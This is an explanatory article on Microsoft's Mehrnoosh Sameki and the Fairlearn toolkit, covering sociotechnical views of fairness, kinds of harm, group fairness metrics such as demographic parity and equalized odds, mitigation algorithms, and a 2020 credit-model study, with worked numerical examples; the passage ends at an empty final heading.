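# Mehrnoosh Sameki on assessing the fairness of AI systems

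## Sameki's view of fairness as a sociotechnical problem

Mehrnoosh Sameki is a computer scientist who leads the development of responsible-AI tools at Microsoft, including tools for assessing fairness. These tools usually assess machine-learning models, which are programs that learn patterns from past cases to make predictions about new ones, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or which words a speaker has said. A model can be accurate on average and still give some people much worse results than others. Sameki helped found Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit that measures such gaps between groups of people and tries to reduce them. She and her colleagues nevertheless see a limited role for software. They advise teams to start by considering how their system could harm people, and they regard algorithmic fixes as partial.

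### Career and authorship

Sameki earned her doctorate at Boston University and worked as a data scientist in retail before joining Microsoft, according to a conference biography, QCon AI's *Mehrnoosh Sameki*. At Microsoft she led product work on Fairlearn and on InterpretML, a package for explaining models' predictions, according to the biography beside her abstract in *Technical Talks*. She says in Microsoft's *Mehrnoosh Sameki* that she has also been an adjunct assistant professor at Boston University since 2020 and teaches responsible AI there. In a November 2025 interview, Microsoft Innovation Podcast's *Agentic AI*, she said her work had moved from fairness tools for conventional models to generative AI and then to agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. She is still at Microsoft, as a Principal PM Manager, according to the programme entry for Sameki (2026), *From Intent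 to Enforcement*, a talk due on 16 December 2026.

Fairlearn began as code accompanying a 2018 paper on fair classification by Alekh Agarwal, Miroslav Dudík, Hanna Wallach and two others. Sameki's biographies call her a co-founder of the project, but Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) do not include her among the six maintainers they name in *Fairlearn*. Her role seems to have been turning the research code into a product that companies could use.

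The fullest statement of the sociotechnical view is in *Fairlearn*, a Microsoft white paper from May 2020 (Bird, Dudík and colleagues, 2020). The Fairlearn project once published a citation entry for the paper that lists nine authors, including Sameki. But a footnote in the paper credits the writing to Sarah Bird, Dudík, Wallach and Kathleen Walker, who drew on materials from Fairlearn contributors and a Microsoft working group on fairness. Sameki is therefore a listed author but probably did not draft the text. She is also one of eleven people credited on a second report, *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The project's user guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, does not name her.

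The word "sociotechnical" comes from texts Sameki co-authored and from unsigned ones. It is prominent in the white paper, and Weerts and colleagues describe the whole project as resting on that understanding of fairness. Sameki did not use the word in her March 2023 talk at QCon London, *Responsible AI*, in the podcast interview she gave there the day before, InfoQ's *Mehrnoosh Sameki on Responsible AI*, or in the 2025 interview. In the 2023 interview she called fairness "a hugely multifaceted concept", one that philosophers, psychologists and sociologists had studied for decades and that technologists could not suddenly define. This is a weaker claim than calling fairness sociotechnical, because it implies nothing about where unfairness comes from or whether software can repair it. But she also said in that interview that "you could never guarantee fairness", which is the white paper's conclusion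 too.

### The argument from causes to harms

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) takes the term "sociotechnical" from science and technology studies, a field of social science. In that field, a sociotechnical system combines social and technical components and needs both to work. A hiring system, for example, includes the screening software, the recruiters who read its rankings and the company rules they follow. Calling unfairness sociotechnical means that it arises from people, institutions and technology together, so changing the software alone cannot resolve it.

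The white paper's argument has four steps:

1. AI systems behave unfairly for social reasons, for technical reasons, and for mixtures of the two. Training data may reflect a society's prejudices. It may also simply contain too few examples of some group.
2. These reasons are hard to tell apart, because they overlap and often make one another worse.
3. A team should therefore judge whether a system is unfair by its effects on people, and not by the causes of those effects.
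4. Because the sources of unfairness are many and complex, nobody can fully "debias" a system or guarantee that it is fair. The realistic goal is to reduce fairness-related harms, meaning a system's negative effects on people, as far as possible.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second holds less generally than it might appear, because an analyst can often find the technical cause of a problem without finding the social cause behind it. Sameki's own examples show this. In the InfoQ interview she distinguished a group that barely appears in the training data from a group that appears often but always with a bad outcome, such as young people in a loan file where every young applicant was rejected. An analyst can tell these cases apart by counting rows, but the count won't show why the bank rejected the young applicants. They may have been poor risks, or the loan officers may have distrusted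 the young.

The third step does not follow from the second alone, because physicians define many diseases by their causes even when the cause is hard to establish in a given patient. A better reason for looking at effects is that someone who wrongly loses a job offer has lost it whatever the cause, and whether or not anybody meant it. Fairlearn's guide takes this further and sets aside intent as well as cause. For the same reason, it avoids the word "bias" when describing what the software does.

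A definition that refers only to effects, though, cannot distinguish a lawful decision from an unlawful one with the same outcome. Selbst and colleagues point out that discrimination law is mainly concerned with procedure. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, but one who fires the same worker for a lawful reason does not. The white paper's definition is also somewhat circular. It says an allocation harm occurs when a system "unfairly" allocates opportunities, so it defines harm in terms of unfairness, which harm was supposed to explain. Removing "unfairly" does not help much, since every lender withholds loans from somebody. A team can use the vocabulary of harm to decide where to look, but someone still has to judge which refusals are unfair.

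The fourth step does not depend on the third, and the number of causes alone would not establish it either, because a team could in principle fix every cause on a long list. Stronger reasons to think fairness cannot be guaranteed are that some of the causes lie outside the software and that people disagree about what fairness requires. Bird and colleagues accept this disagreement when they write that no single definition of fairness will apply equally well in all settings. A team can sometimes guarantee a numerical limit, for example that the gap between two groups' approval rates on a particular dataset stays below two percentage points, but meeting that limit does not necessarily make the system fair.

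### Five kinds of harm

In her 2023 talk Sameki credited the classification of harms to Crawford and colleagues at Microsoft Research. The white paper illustrates five kinds:

- Allocation harm: a system unfairly gives or withholds opportunities, resources or information. A résumé screener that learned from the résumés of current technology workers, among whom women are scarce, may withhold jobs from women.
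- Quality-of-service harm: a system works less well for some people than for others. A face recognition system may fail more often on particular skin tones.
- Stereotyping: a system reinforces a social stereotype. The Turkish sentence "O bir hemşire" does not specify gender, and a translation system renders it as "She is a nurse".
- Denigration: a system is actively derogatory or offensive, as when a chatbot picks up hate speech from malicious users.
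- Over- or underrepresentation: a system shows too much or too little of some group, or treats it as if it did not exist. An image search for "chief executive officer" may return mostly men.

The list has varied since. In the podcast interview, Sameki grouped the last three as representational harm. Fairlearn's guide lists four kinds of harm and notes that the list is not exhaustive.

A single fault can cause both a quality-of-service harm and an allocation harm, which the white paper allows for, since its kinds of harm are not mutually exclusive. By the guide's definition, a quality-of-service harm can occur even if the system withholds nothing, as when a voice assistant keeps mishearing a user. The same speech recognizer could also affect who gets a job. In an invented example, an employer uses it to transcribe candidates' interview answers, and a second model scores the transcripts. The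 recognizer gets 5 words in 100 wrong for native speakers and 15 in 100 for non-native speakers. The garbled transcripts score badly, and 40 per cent of native speakers reach the next round, compared with 25 per cent of non-native speakers.

Either harm can still occur without the other. If staff correct the transcripts by hand before scoring, the two groups may advance at the same rate even though the recognizer still transcribes one group's speech less accurately. If the supplier fixes the recognizer instead, the scoring model may still give lower scores to unfamiliar phrasing, and the gap in advancement will persist. The distinction therefore classifies effects rather than systems, and each kind of effect requires its own measurements. This matters because the supplier may see only the error rates and the employer only the list of who advanced.

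Fairlearn covers only these two kinds of harm because, according to its guide, they are the "easiest to measure". For each person in a dataset, the software needs a prediction, a label for the person's group, and usually a correct answer to compare the prediction with. It can then compare averages between groups. The nurse translation does not fit this format. "She is a nurse" is an acceptable translation of the Turkish, so no single output counts as an error. The harm comes from a pattern across thousands of translations and falls largely on people who never used the translator. The image search partly fits. Anyone can count the women in the results, but people can disagree about whether to compare their share with the share of women among actual chief executives or among adults.

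According to the white paper, Fairlearn can reduce these other harms only indirectly, where they result from an allocation or quality-of-service harm. Broader matters such as justice and due process are also out of scope. This restriction was tolerable for software that screened loan applications but became serious once models began to produce text for the public. In 2023, Sameki told an interviewer that generative AI "needs fundamentally different tools" and named stereotyping and demeaning language among the things to measure. Such tools now exist, and they have drawn an old complaint. The abstract of *No, you can't 'eval' your way to fairness*, a practitioner's talk at PyCon DE, grants that off-the-shelf libraries catch obvious failures such as slurs, but calls it "fairness washing" to install one and consider the job done.

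### Individuals and groups

In the podcast interview, Sameki's working definition of fairness is that AI systems should treat similarly situated people the same regardless of attributes such as gender, religion or age. Read literally, this definition calls for comparing individuals who are alike in the respects that matter. Fairlearn instead implements group fairness, which compares statistics between groups of people, and according to its white paper it does not support "individual fairness".

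Group fairness and individual fairness can each exist without the other. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, but picks the men by income and the women by lottery. The approval rates are equal, yet a woman with a high income may be rejected while a woman with a low income, or a man with the same income as hers, is approved. Suppose instead that the lender approves everyone above a fixed income, and that 60 of the men and 40 of the women are above it. Applicants with the same income are then treated the same, but the group rates differ by 20 percentage points. Whether that is fair depends on whether income is the right basis for calling applicants similar, given how they came by it, and comparing approval rates cannot settle that question.

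Her interviewer, Roland Meertens, asked how one determines that two users are in a similar situation. Sameki answered that the data must contain a sensitive attribute, such as gender, so that a team can see how the model treats the groups it defines. This doesn't fully answer his question, because a sensitive attribute shows which group each person belongs to but not which people are in similar situations. In her talk the next day, she stated the principle in terms of "similarly situated groups of people", which blurs the distinction between belonging to a group and being in a similar situation.

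One measure Sameki recommends compares qualified applicants only with other qualified applicants, and unqualified with unqualified, which builds a crude notion of similarity into a group statistic. The measure is only as reliable as the record of who was qualified. In her talk, she also described a check on individual cases, separate from Fairlearn, in which software searches for the smallest change to an applicant's data that would reverse the model's decision. If changing only the applicant's gender would turn a rejection into an approval, she said, there is a fairness issue. This check is close to her stated principle, but it can miss indirect effects of gender. In a hiring project she worked on, gaps in employment indirectly revealed gender because of maternity leave. A model that never received gender as an input but penalized such gaps would pass the check and still put women at a disadvantage.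 Group comparisons can catch this, which is a reasonable argument for using them, though it does not follow from her definition of fairness.

### The objection from abstraction

Selbst and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, raise a more basic difficulty that applies to both group and individual measures. Computer scientists use abstraction to describe a system only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. Researchers on fair machine learning have treated fairness as a property of a system described this way. But Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that ascribing them to a tool inside such a system is a category error. They criticize the field's general method, though they praise most of the individual work, and identify five "traps" that follow from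 the error.

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness matters. The main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The software produces a score, but a judge decides on release, bail or detention. Suppose the tool recommends release for 60 per cent of defendants in each of two groups, and the judge follows it for one group but overrides a quarter of the release recommendations for the other. The second group's release rate falls to 45 per cent, 15 points below the first group's, even though the tool treated both groups equally by this measure. Starting from harm helps here because it directs attention to detention, which is what hurts people, rather than to the score. But Fairlearn's measures take the model's predictions as input. Unless the team also collects the judges' decisions, it will measure disparities in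 the tool's predictions rather than in detention.

Designers fall into the portability trap when they carry a solution from one social setting to another. Selbst and colleagues call the 2018 paper from which Fairlearn grew "a stand-out example of abstract and portable design", because it describes a wrapper that makes the outputs of any classifier fair. Two years later Dudík and Wallach, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, helped to write the white paper, which contains something like a reply. When they and others took the method to companies, they found that practitioners usually had more fundamental fairness problems to deal with before such an algorithm could be useful, and that assessment was the common need. The wrappers stayed in the toolkit, but assessment and worked examples for particular uses became central to it. Experience with users seems to have prompted this real concession to the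 criticism.

The reply is weaker on formalism, the mistake of taking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness is partly a matter of procedure, varies with context and stays open to political dispute. They cite the American guideline that flags a hiring test if one group's selection rate is under 80 per cent of another's. In law, that ratio is only the start of the inquiry. A court then considers whether the test relates to the job and whether a less discriminatory one would work as well. Fairlearn offers a choice of measures, and Sameki has teams choose among them by describing what "disaster would look like" to them. This respects context but leaves the choice with the company, and the people subject to the system might describe the disaster differently. The white paper expresses the hope that affected people will help to shape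 Fairlearn, but that would not give them a say in any particular assessment.

A test on stored data cannot reveal ripple effects, which are changes in people's behaviour after a system is introduced. Fairlearn's user guide, which explains all five traps, gives the example of loan officers who stop discussing cases with clients and colleagues because the score seems good enough. Sameki's advice to keep monitoring and feedback loops running after release is the appropriate response, provided the monitoring covers the loan officers' behaviour as well as the model.

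That leaves solutionism, the assumption that the remedy must involve technology. Selbst and colleagues would have designers question this assumption before anything else. In the court example, designers would compare a risk score with existing human practice and with policies that make the score unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default. Sameki starts by asking a team what fairness harm "your AI could have", when the team already has an AI. She does list "fit for purpose" among the goals of Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI, and a strict reviewer could stop a project on that ground. But when she describes what a team learns from filling in the company's impact assessment form, she imagines it concluding that it should perhaps use a fairness tool.

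## Choosing sensitive features and measures of disparity

Once a team has worked out how its system might harm people, it must decide which groups to compare and on what measure. Fairness researchers call an attribute that defines the groups, such as sex, race or age, a sensitive feature. The suspected harm should guide the choice. For a speech recognizer that may transcribe some people's speech incorrectly, comparing native with non-native speakers is probably more useful than comparing people by religion. Sameki used this example in her 2023 talk, and Fairlearn's guide uses native language to show that a sensitive feature need not be private information.

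The available data also limit the choice. In *Model understanding with Azure Machine Learning*, Minsoo Thigpen and Sameki (2021) used American census records from 1994 for a loan demonstration. The records list everyone as male or female, so a developer cannot use them to check how a model treats non-binary people, whom Sameki includes in her examples.

### Sensitive features in training and evaluation

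In the InfoQ interview, Roland Meertens asked whether teams should gather such data. Sameki recommended that, "if they could legally collect it", teams leave it out of training and use it when they evaluate the model. This is possible because in an assessment, as Weerts and colleagues explain, Fairlearn uses the sensitive feature only to sort the model's predictions into groups for comparison, so the model doesn't need it.

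Her reason for keeping the data is that other features reveal the same information. She mentioned neighbourhood and, from her hiring project, employment gaps due to maternity leave. Suppose 30 of 100 women and 5 of 100 men who apply for a job have a long gap in employment, and a model that does not use gender rejects everyone with such a gap. Deleting the gender column would change none of these rejections, but it would prevent the employer from seeing that 30 of the 35 people rejected were women.

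Dudík and colleagues found that a model that did not use sex still made different errors for men and women in a file of over 300,000 loan applications. They also quote a January 2019 letter in which New York's insurance regulator told life insurers not to use a model unless they could establish that its data source was "not based in any way on race", among other characteristics. An insurer would struggle to establish that without knowing anyone's race.

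Sameki's advice to leave the sensitive feature out of training is less well supported. Fairlearn's maintainers point out that a model need not ignore a feature just because it is called sensitive, and that including it is sometimes better. In her hiring example, if a long employment gap usually means parental leave for women and something else for men, it may predict job performance differently for each, but a model without gender has to treat the gap the same way for everybody. Employers and lenders may not be legally allowed to use gender this way, though, so leaving it out is a sensible default in hiring and lending, her usual examples.

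A team can also break her rule by accident. Sameki's slides, *Responsible ML*, refer readers to Microsoft's guide *Use Azure Machine Learning with the Fairlearn open-source package*, which includes sample code for a loan model. The code copies race and sex into a separate table and creates a table `X` without them, but then trains the model on rows from `X_raw`, the original table, which still contains both. The guide labels the removal optional, so training on race and sex does not contradict it, but a reader who copies the code will probably believe that the model does not use them. The fairness dashboard will not reveal the mistake, because it receives only predictions, outcomes and groups.

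The code in Microsoft's Chinese edition of the guide has the same fault. Microsoft planned to end support in June 2026 for the version of its software that the guide uses, which should mean fewer teams copy the code.

### Error analysis as a fallback

Some customers tell Sameki that they are not allowed to collect sensitive data. She recommends error analysis, which automatically searches for cohorts in which a model errs unusually often. A cohort is a subset of the data defined by one or more features, sensitive or not.

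Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes two ways to find cohorts with high error rates. In the first, the software builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the data on whichever input features best separate the model's errors from its correct predictions. It reports each cohort's error rate, number of cases and share of all errors. The number of cases matters because a tiny cohort can have an extreme error rate by chance. In the second, the user picks one or two features and the software draws a grid coloured by error rate. The grid's usefulness depends on the user's guess about where the problem lies, whereas the tree can find combinations that nobody thought to check.

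Sameki illustrates the need for error analysis with an imagined model that is 95 per cent accurate overall but wrong 95 per cent of the time about Middle Eastern women under 40. Both figures can be true if these women make up no more than about 5 per cent of the data. She recommends error analysis as a fallback for customers whose data lacks columns for ethnicity, sex and age. But the tree splits on input features, so it could isolate this cohort only if their data contained close substitutes.

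They may instead find a cohort that matches no protected group. In *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis*, Besmira Nushi (2021) introduced the tool with an income-prediction model that was wrong for 23.65 per cent of people overall, but for 96.77 per cent of those who were married, had capital gains above $4,401 and had more than 12 years of education. American credit law protects marital status, but few fairness assessments set out to protect people with this combination of features. Sameki hopes that fixing such cohorts will improve the model for everyone, and says that the features defining them may correlate with a sensitive feature the team never collected.

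A more serious limit is that a system can withhold opportunities unfairly without making any recorded errors. In the loan file Sameki described, the bank had rejected every young applicant. A model that also rejected them all would match the file's decisions, so error analysis would not reveal the problem. The Responsible AI dashboard, Microsoft's tool for combining several kinds of model assessment, has separate components for error analysis and fairness analysis. Only the fairness component starts from groups defined by attributes such as sex, race and age.

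### Performance and selection rate

Sameki sorts fairness measures into two kinds. Disparity in performance is a gap between groups in how well the model predicts, for example in its accuracy. Disparity in selection rate, which her slides call "disparity in predictions", is a gap between groups in the share of people who receive the favourable prediction, such as an approved loan. A team needs a record of true outcomes to measure performance, but it can calculate selection rates from the predictions alone.

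Comparing accuracy across groups can reveal quality-of-service harm in a speech recognizer, where greater accuracy is better service, while comparing a lender's approval rates can reveal allocation harm. Prediction errors can also cause allocation harm, as when a reliable applicant loses a loan because the lender's model wrongly predicts that she will default. Dudík and colleagues therefore suggest comparing overall accuracy where a more accurate prediction means a better experience for the user. For decisions that allocate something, they suggest comparing either selection rates or the rates at which the model approves qualified and unqualified people. They put fraud detection among the cases for overall accuracy, which is doubtful, since a customer whom the system wrongly flags may lose access to her money.

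For quality of service they also describe bounded group loss, which sets a minimum for every group without requiring the groups to be equal. Suppose a speech recognizer gets 95 per cent of words right for native speakers and 85 per cent for non-native speakers. The supplier could equalize accuracy by making it worse for native speakers, which would help nobody. A minimum of 90 per cent for each group rules that out.

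Two criteria are especially common for allocation decisions. Let Ŷ = 1 stand for an approval and Ŷ = 0 for a rejection. Let Y = 1 stand for an applicant who is creditworthy and Y = 0 for one who is not, and let G be the applicant's group. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) = P(Ŷ = 1), for every group g.

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among applicants with the same true outcome:

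P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y), for every group g and for y = 0 and y = 1.

When y = 1, this probability is the true positive rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves. When y = 0, it is the false positive rate, the share of uncreditworthy applicants it approves.

Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* explains how the toolkit turns each criterion into a single number. For demographic parity, it subtracts the lowest group's selection rate from the highest, or divides the lowest by the highest. For equalized odds, it reports the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates.

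Differences and ratios can give different impressions of the same disparity. If a scholarship goes to 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another, the difference is one percentage point, but members of the first group are twice as likely to get it. Thigpen and Sameki confuse the two measures when they describe an 18.3-point gap in selection rates as "18.3% more males" qualifying for a loan. If the rates were, say, 38.3 and 20 per cent, the model would approve men almost twice as often as women.

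### An example with 200 applicants

Suppose a lender's model screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 |
| Other applicants approved | 4 of 40 | 6 of 60 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
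| Selection rate | 58% | 42% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 16 percentage points. Fairlearn's page on metrics wrongly calls equalized odds "stricter than demographic parity", since a model can satisfy the first and fail the second. Error analysis would not reveal the gap either, because the model's error rate is 10% for applicants in both groups.

The gap arises because the groups contain different shares of creditworthy applicants. A group's selection rate is its true positive rate times its creditworthy share, plus its false positive rate times the remaining share. Write TPR and FPR for the two rates, and p for the creditworthy share. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the gap in selection rates is

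(TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B) = (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.16.

A model can therefore satisfy both criteria only if the groups have equal shares of creditworthy applicants, or if it approves creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants at the same rate, which makes it useless for telling the two apart.

The lender could equalize the selection rates by approving 58 applicants from group B. But group B has only 40 creditworthy applicants, so at least 18 of the approvals would go to people who are not creditworthy. The false positive rate would rise to at least 18 in 60, or 30 per cent, three times group A's. At least 31 per cent of the loans to group B would go to people who are not creditworthy, compared with 7 per cent in group A. Fairlearn's maintainers quote a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, which warns that a company that selects carelessly from one group to match another's rate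 can give the first group a bad track record. Cutting group A's approvals to 42 would avoid the extra bad loans, but the lender would then refuse at least 18 creditworthy people in group A, up from 6 now.

Whether the original model performs equally well for both groups also depends on the measure. Dudík and colleagues count precision, the share of approvals that go to creditworthy people, as a measure of performance. It is 93 per cent in group A (54 of 58) and 86 per cent in group B (36 of 42).

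A gap in selection rates can also disappear when a team divides the data further. Fairlearn's maintainers cite graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when the university admitted men at a higher rate than women. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. Of 85 departments, four showed a bias against women and six a bias against men. The maintainers recommend checking such subgroups, but they warn that small groups give unreliable rates and that a team making many comparisons will find some gaps by chance.

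### Who describes the disaster

According to Fairlearn's guide, conflicts between fairness criteria come from different understandings of fairness, so a team cannot settle them with mathematics. To choose a measure, Sameki asks the team what disaster would look like to them. Some companies want the favourable outcome to be equally common in every demographic group, which leads to demographic parity. In hiring, a team may want qualified candidates to have the same chance of acceptance whatever their gender, and unqualified candidates the same chance of rejection, which leads to equalized odds. Sameki said demographic parity was one of the most common choices among customers.

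Managers can answer her question without any statistics, and their answer gives an analyst something definite to compute. But the analyst hears only the company's answer, and applicants may consider a different outcome the disaster. The lender in the example might reasonably name a rise in bad loans. Equalized odds would suit it well, since its model already meets that criterion. People in group B might reasonably name the 16-point gap, particularly if past discrimination helps explain why fewer of them count as creditworthy.

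In the project's guide, Fairlearn's maintainers now warn that practitioners with no process for engaging stakeholders may rely on their own experiences and identities, and so overlook harms. Their definition of stakeholders includes people who never use a system, such as those whose transactions a fraud detector wrongly flags. Sameki told InfoQ that teams weigh fairness against performance "with the stakeholders in the room", but she did not say whether those stakeholders include the people the system assesses.

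Inviting applicants would make it harder for a lender to pick a measure simply because its model already passes. The disagreement would continue, and somebody would still have to decide. Members of group A who stood to lose approvals under demographic parity, for example, might well oppose it.

### Labels that may be wrong

The example assumed that the lender knows who is creditworthy. In practice, it knows who repaid earlier loans, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Fairlearn's maintainers state that equalized odds assumes the label is valid in this sense.

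If the assumption fails, the measure can hide the harm it is meant to detect. Suppose that 20 of the 60 group B applicants labelled uncreditworthy in the records would in fact repay, and that the model approves 2 of these 20. Group B then has 60 creditworthy applicants, the same number as group A, and the model approves only 38 of them. Its real true positive rate for group B is 63 per cent, 27 points below group A's, although the lender's assessment shows no gap. The 16-point gap in selection rates would still be visible, because demographic parity does not use labels, but it would be the same if the labels were correct.

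Fairlearn's maintainers suggest demographic parity when a team knows its data are biased, and equalized odds when the historical record is sound. The advice is reasonable, but a team cannot tell from the labels alone which situation it is in. This problem is acute in hiring. Sameki describes equalized odds as comparing candidates who are qualified "based on ground truths", but a company's record of who was qualified often consists of its own managers' past judgements, which may themselves need to be checked for bias.

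Weerts and colleagues cite a health-care system that was less likely to recommend Black patients for extra care than white patients who were similarly ill. In the 2019 study behind the example, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues traced the problem to the label. The system predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need, but American health care spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. The system could therefore predict cost accurately and still underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

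Fairlearn's guide lists several checks on construct validity, drawn from work by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach. One is whether a label agrees with other accepted measures of the same thing. Obermeyer's team did this by comparing patients' risk scores with their number of chronic illnesses, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

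## What automated mitigation can and cannot do

After finding a disparity, a team can collect better data, change the decision process, or use one of Fairlearn's mitigation algorithms, which alter a model's training or its predictions to reduce the measured gap. The two 2020 reports that list Sameki as an author describe two kinds of algorithm, postprocessing and reductions. Both use the team's groups, labels and measure without checking them, so if the label is wrong, the algorithm will equalize the wrong quantity.

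### Separate thresholds for each group

Postprocessing changes the cut-off that turns a model's scores into decisions, without retraining the model. Suppose a lender's model predicts each applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 per cent. If this rule excludes a larger share of creditworthy men than of creditworthy women, the algorithm searches for separate cut-offs, say 12 per cent for men and 9 per cent for women, that meet the chosen fairness criterion with the least loss of accuracy.

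To apply separate cut-offs for men and women, the lender has to know each applicant's sex when it makes a decision. Bird and colleagues warn that a sensitive feature may be unavailable at that point, inappropriate to use or prohibited by law. Dudík and colleagues describe such cut-offs as illegal under the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though its regulations allow a narrow exception for age.

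Separate cut-offs are also hard to reconcile with Sameki's definition of fairness as treating similarly situated people the same. In the example, a man with a predicted risk of 11 per cent gets a loan and a woman with the same predicted risk does not. A defender of separate cut-offs could reply that the two are not similarly situated if the model overstates men's risk, but the lender would have to show that it does.

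### Reweighting and retraining

The reductions approach changes how the model learns, so the finished model doesn't need the sensitive feature. It comes from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, the paper that Fairlearn's first code accompanied. They keep the usual aim of making as few errors as possible and add a limit, ε, on disparity. With Ŷ for the decision, Y for the true outcome and G for the group, as before, the problem for demographic parity is:

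minimize P(Ŷ ≠ Y)

subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε, for every group g.

For equalized odds, the same kind of limit applies separately to creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants.

Most learning software cannot accept a limit like this, but much of it can accept weights that make some training examples count more than others. Agarwal and colleagues convert the limit into weights by putting a price on breaking it. In the language of game theory, one player picks the model that minimizes errors plus penalties, and the other raises the price of whichever limits the model breaks. In practice the loop runs as follows:

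1. Train a model on the data with ordinary weights.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
3. Where the gap is larger than ε, make approvals costlier in the group with the high rate and cheaper in the group with the low rate.
4. Turn these prices into new weights, retrain, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when neither player could gain more than a preset amount by changing its choice.

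The lender's model approved 58 of 100 applicants in group A and 42 of 100 in group B. At first, every mistake carries a penalty of 1. Suppose the loop then adds a penalty of 0.2 for each approval in group A and subtracts 0.2 for each approval in group B. Refusing a creditworthy applicant in group A now has a weight of 0.8, because refusal avoids the added penalty, while approving an uncreditworthy one has a weight of 1.2. These weights are reversed in group B, so the retrained model will lean towards approving people there. If the added penalty rises above 1, approving a creditworthy person in group A carries a larger penalty than refusing them, and the algorithm reverses that person's label in the training data. Sameki alludes to this in her 2023 talk when she says the method may "possibly sometimes relabel" the data.

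For each applicant, the software randomly draws one of the models the loop has trained and uses its prediction, so two identical applicants can receive different decisions. A lender that must explain its refusals might find that hard to defend. The paper therefore offers a simpler alternative, grid search, which tries a range of penalties for violating the fairness constraint and trains one ordinary model for each. This is practical with two groups, but with four the search would have to cover three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

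Agarwal and colleagues tested the lottery version on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, bar examination results and occupation, and held back a quarter of each for testing. It generally matched or beat the older methods. Postprocessing reduced disparities to levels statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more errors. To keep the comparison even, they gave every method the sensitive feature at prediction time as well as in training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well reductions work when the feature is unavailable at prediction time, and their main practical attraction is that they don't need it then. Their advantage in accuracy over postprocessing may also be small. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes an adjustment made after training that matched methods that alter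 training almost exactly.

### Choosing a trade-off

In her talk, Sameki presents the reductions approach as a way to give a team several models to choose from, with each pass through the loop yielding one model. That describes grid search better than the main algorithm, which combines the models from its passes into one that picks among them at random. The main algorithm offers a choice only if someone reruns it with different limits. Either way, the team sees a chart that plots each model's disparity against its performance.

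Sameki told InfoQ that a team might accept a 5 per cent loss of performance for a given gain in fairness. She added that fairness and performance do not always conflict, and that improving fairness sometimes improves performance for everyone. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, wants firms to state explicitly how they balance fairness, performance and inclusion.

The chart makes it harder to settle the matter by default, because someone has to choose a model. But it reduces the effect on people to one number, the size of the gap between two groups, which can close because one group does better or because the other does worse.

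### The 2020 credit-model study

In one study, Dudík, Sameki and colleagues at Microsoft and the accounting firm EY used over 300,000 loan applications, each with 121 features and a record of whether the borrower defaulted. About 8 per cent had. They trained a model of 100 decision trees on 70 per cent of the applications, without using sex as an input, and tested it on the rest. They counted applicants as automatically refused if their predicted risk exceeded a cut-off.

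They assumed that lending to someone who defaults costs the lender 11.5 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. Because so few applicants defaulted, this made the lender's cost proportional to the plain average of two error rates: the share of creditworthy applicants refused and the share of defaulters approved. Their fairness measure was the equalized odds difference, the larger of the gaps between men and women in these two rates.

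| | Initial model | Separate thresholds | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy women refused | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Creditworthy men refused | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| Defaulting women approved | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Defaulting men approved | 31% | 35% | 33% |
| Equalized odds difference | 8 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Average of the two error rates | 32% | 32% | 32% |

Both algorithms cut the gap from 8 percentage points to 1 with no statistically significant cost to the lender. Moving a single cut-off for everybody worked far worse, because narrowing the gap to 4 points raised the average error rate to 40 per cent. The 1-point gap left by the algorithms has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, largely because the test data contained few defaulters.

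Grid search narrowed the gap mostly by refusing more women. If women default at the file's average rate, 1,000 female applicants include 920 who would repay and 80 who would not. The new model refuses about 46 more of the 920 and approves about 4 fewer of the 80. If a bad loan loses the lender 11.5 times what a good loan earns, the lender breaks even, because avoiding 4 bad loans makes up for losing 46 good ones. The women break even only if defaulting hurts a borrower 11.5 times as much as a wrongful refusal hurts an applicant. Default can do serious damage, including bankruptcy, but nobody asked the applicants how they would weigh it against a wrongful refusal. Dudík and colleagues acknowledge that a better analysis would let the costs of errors differ by group and by type of error. They also note that using sex during training may be legally problematic, even if the finished model never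 receives it.

The study is good evidence that an algorithm can nearly close a gap between two groups on a large and realistic dataset. It cannot show whether gaps by race or age, or gaps affecting older women, widened. Because the dataset records whether each applicant defaulted, it presumably contains only people who received loans, so the results may not apply to the kinds of applicants lenders had turned away.

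### Whether the repair lasts

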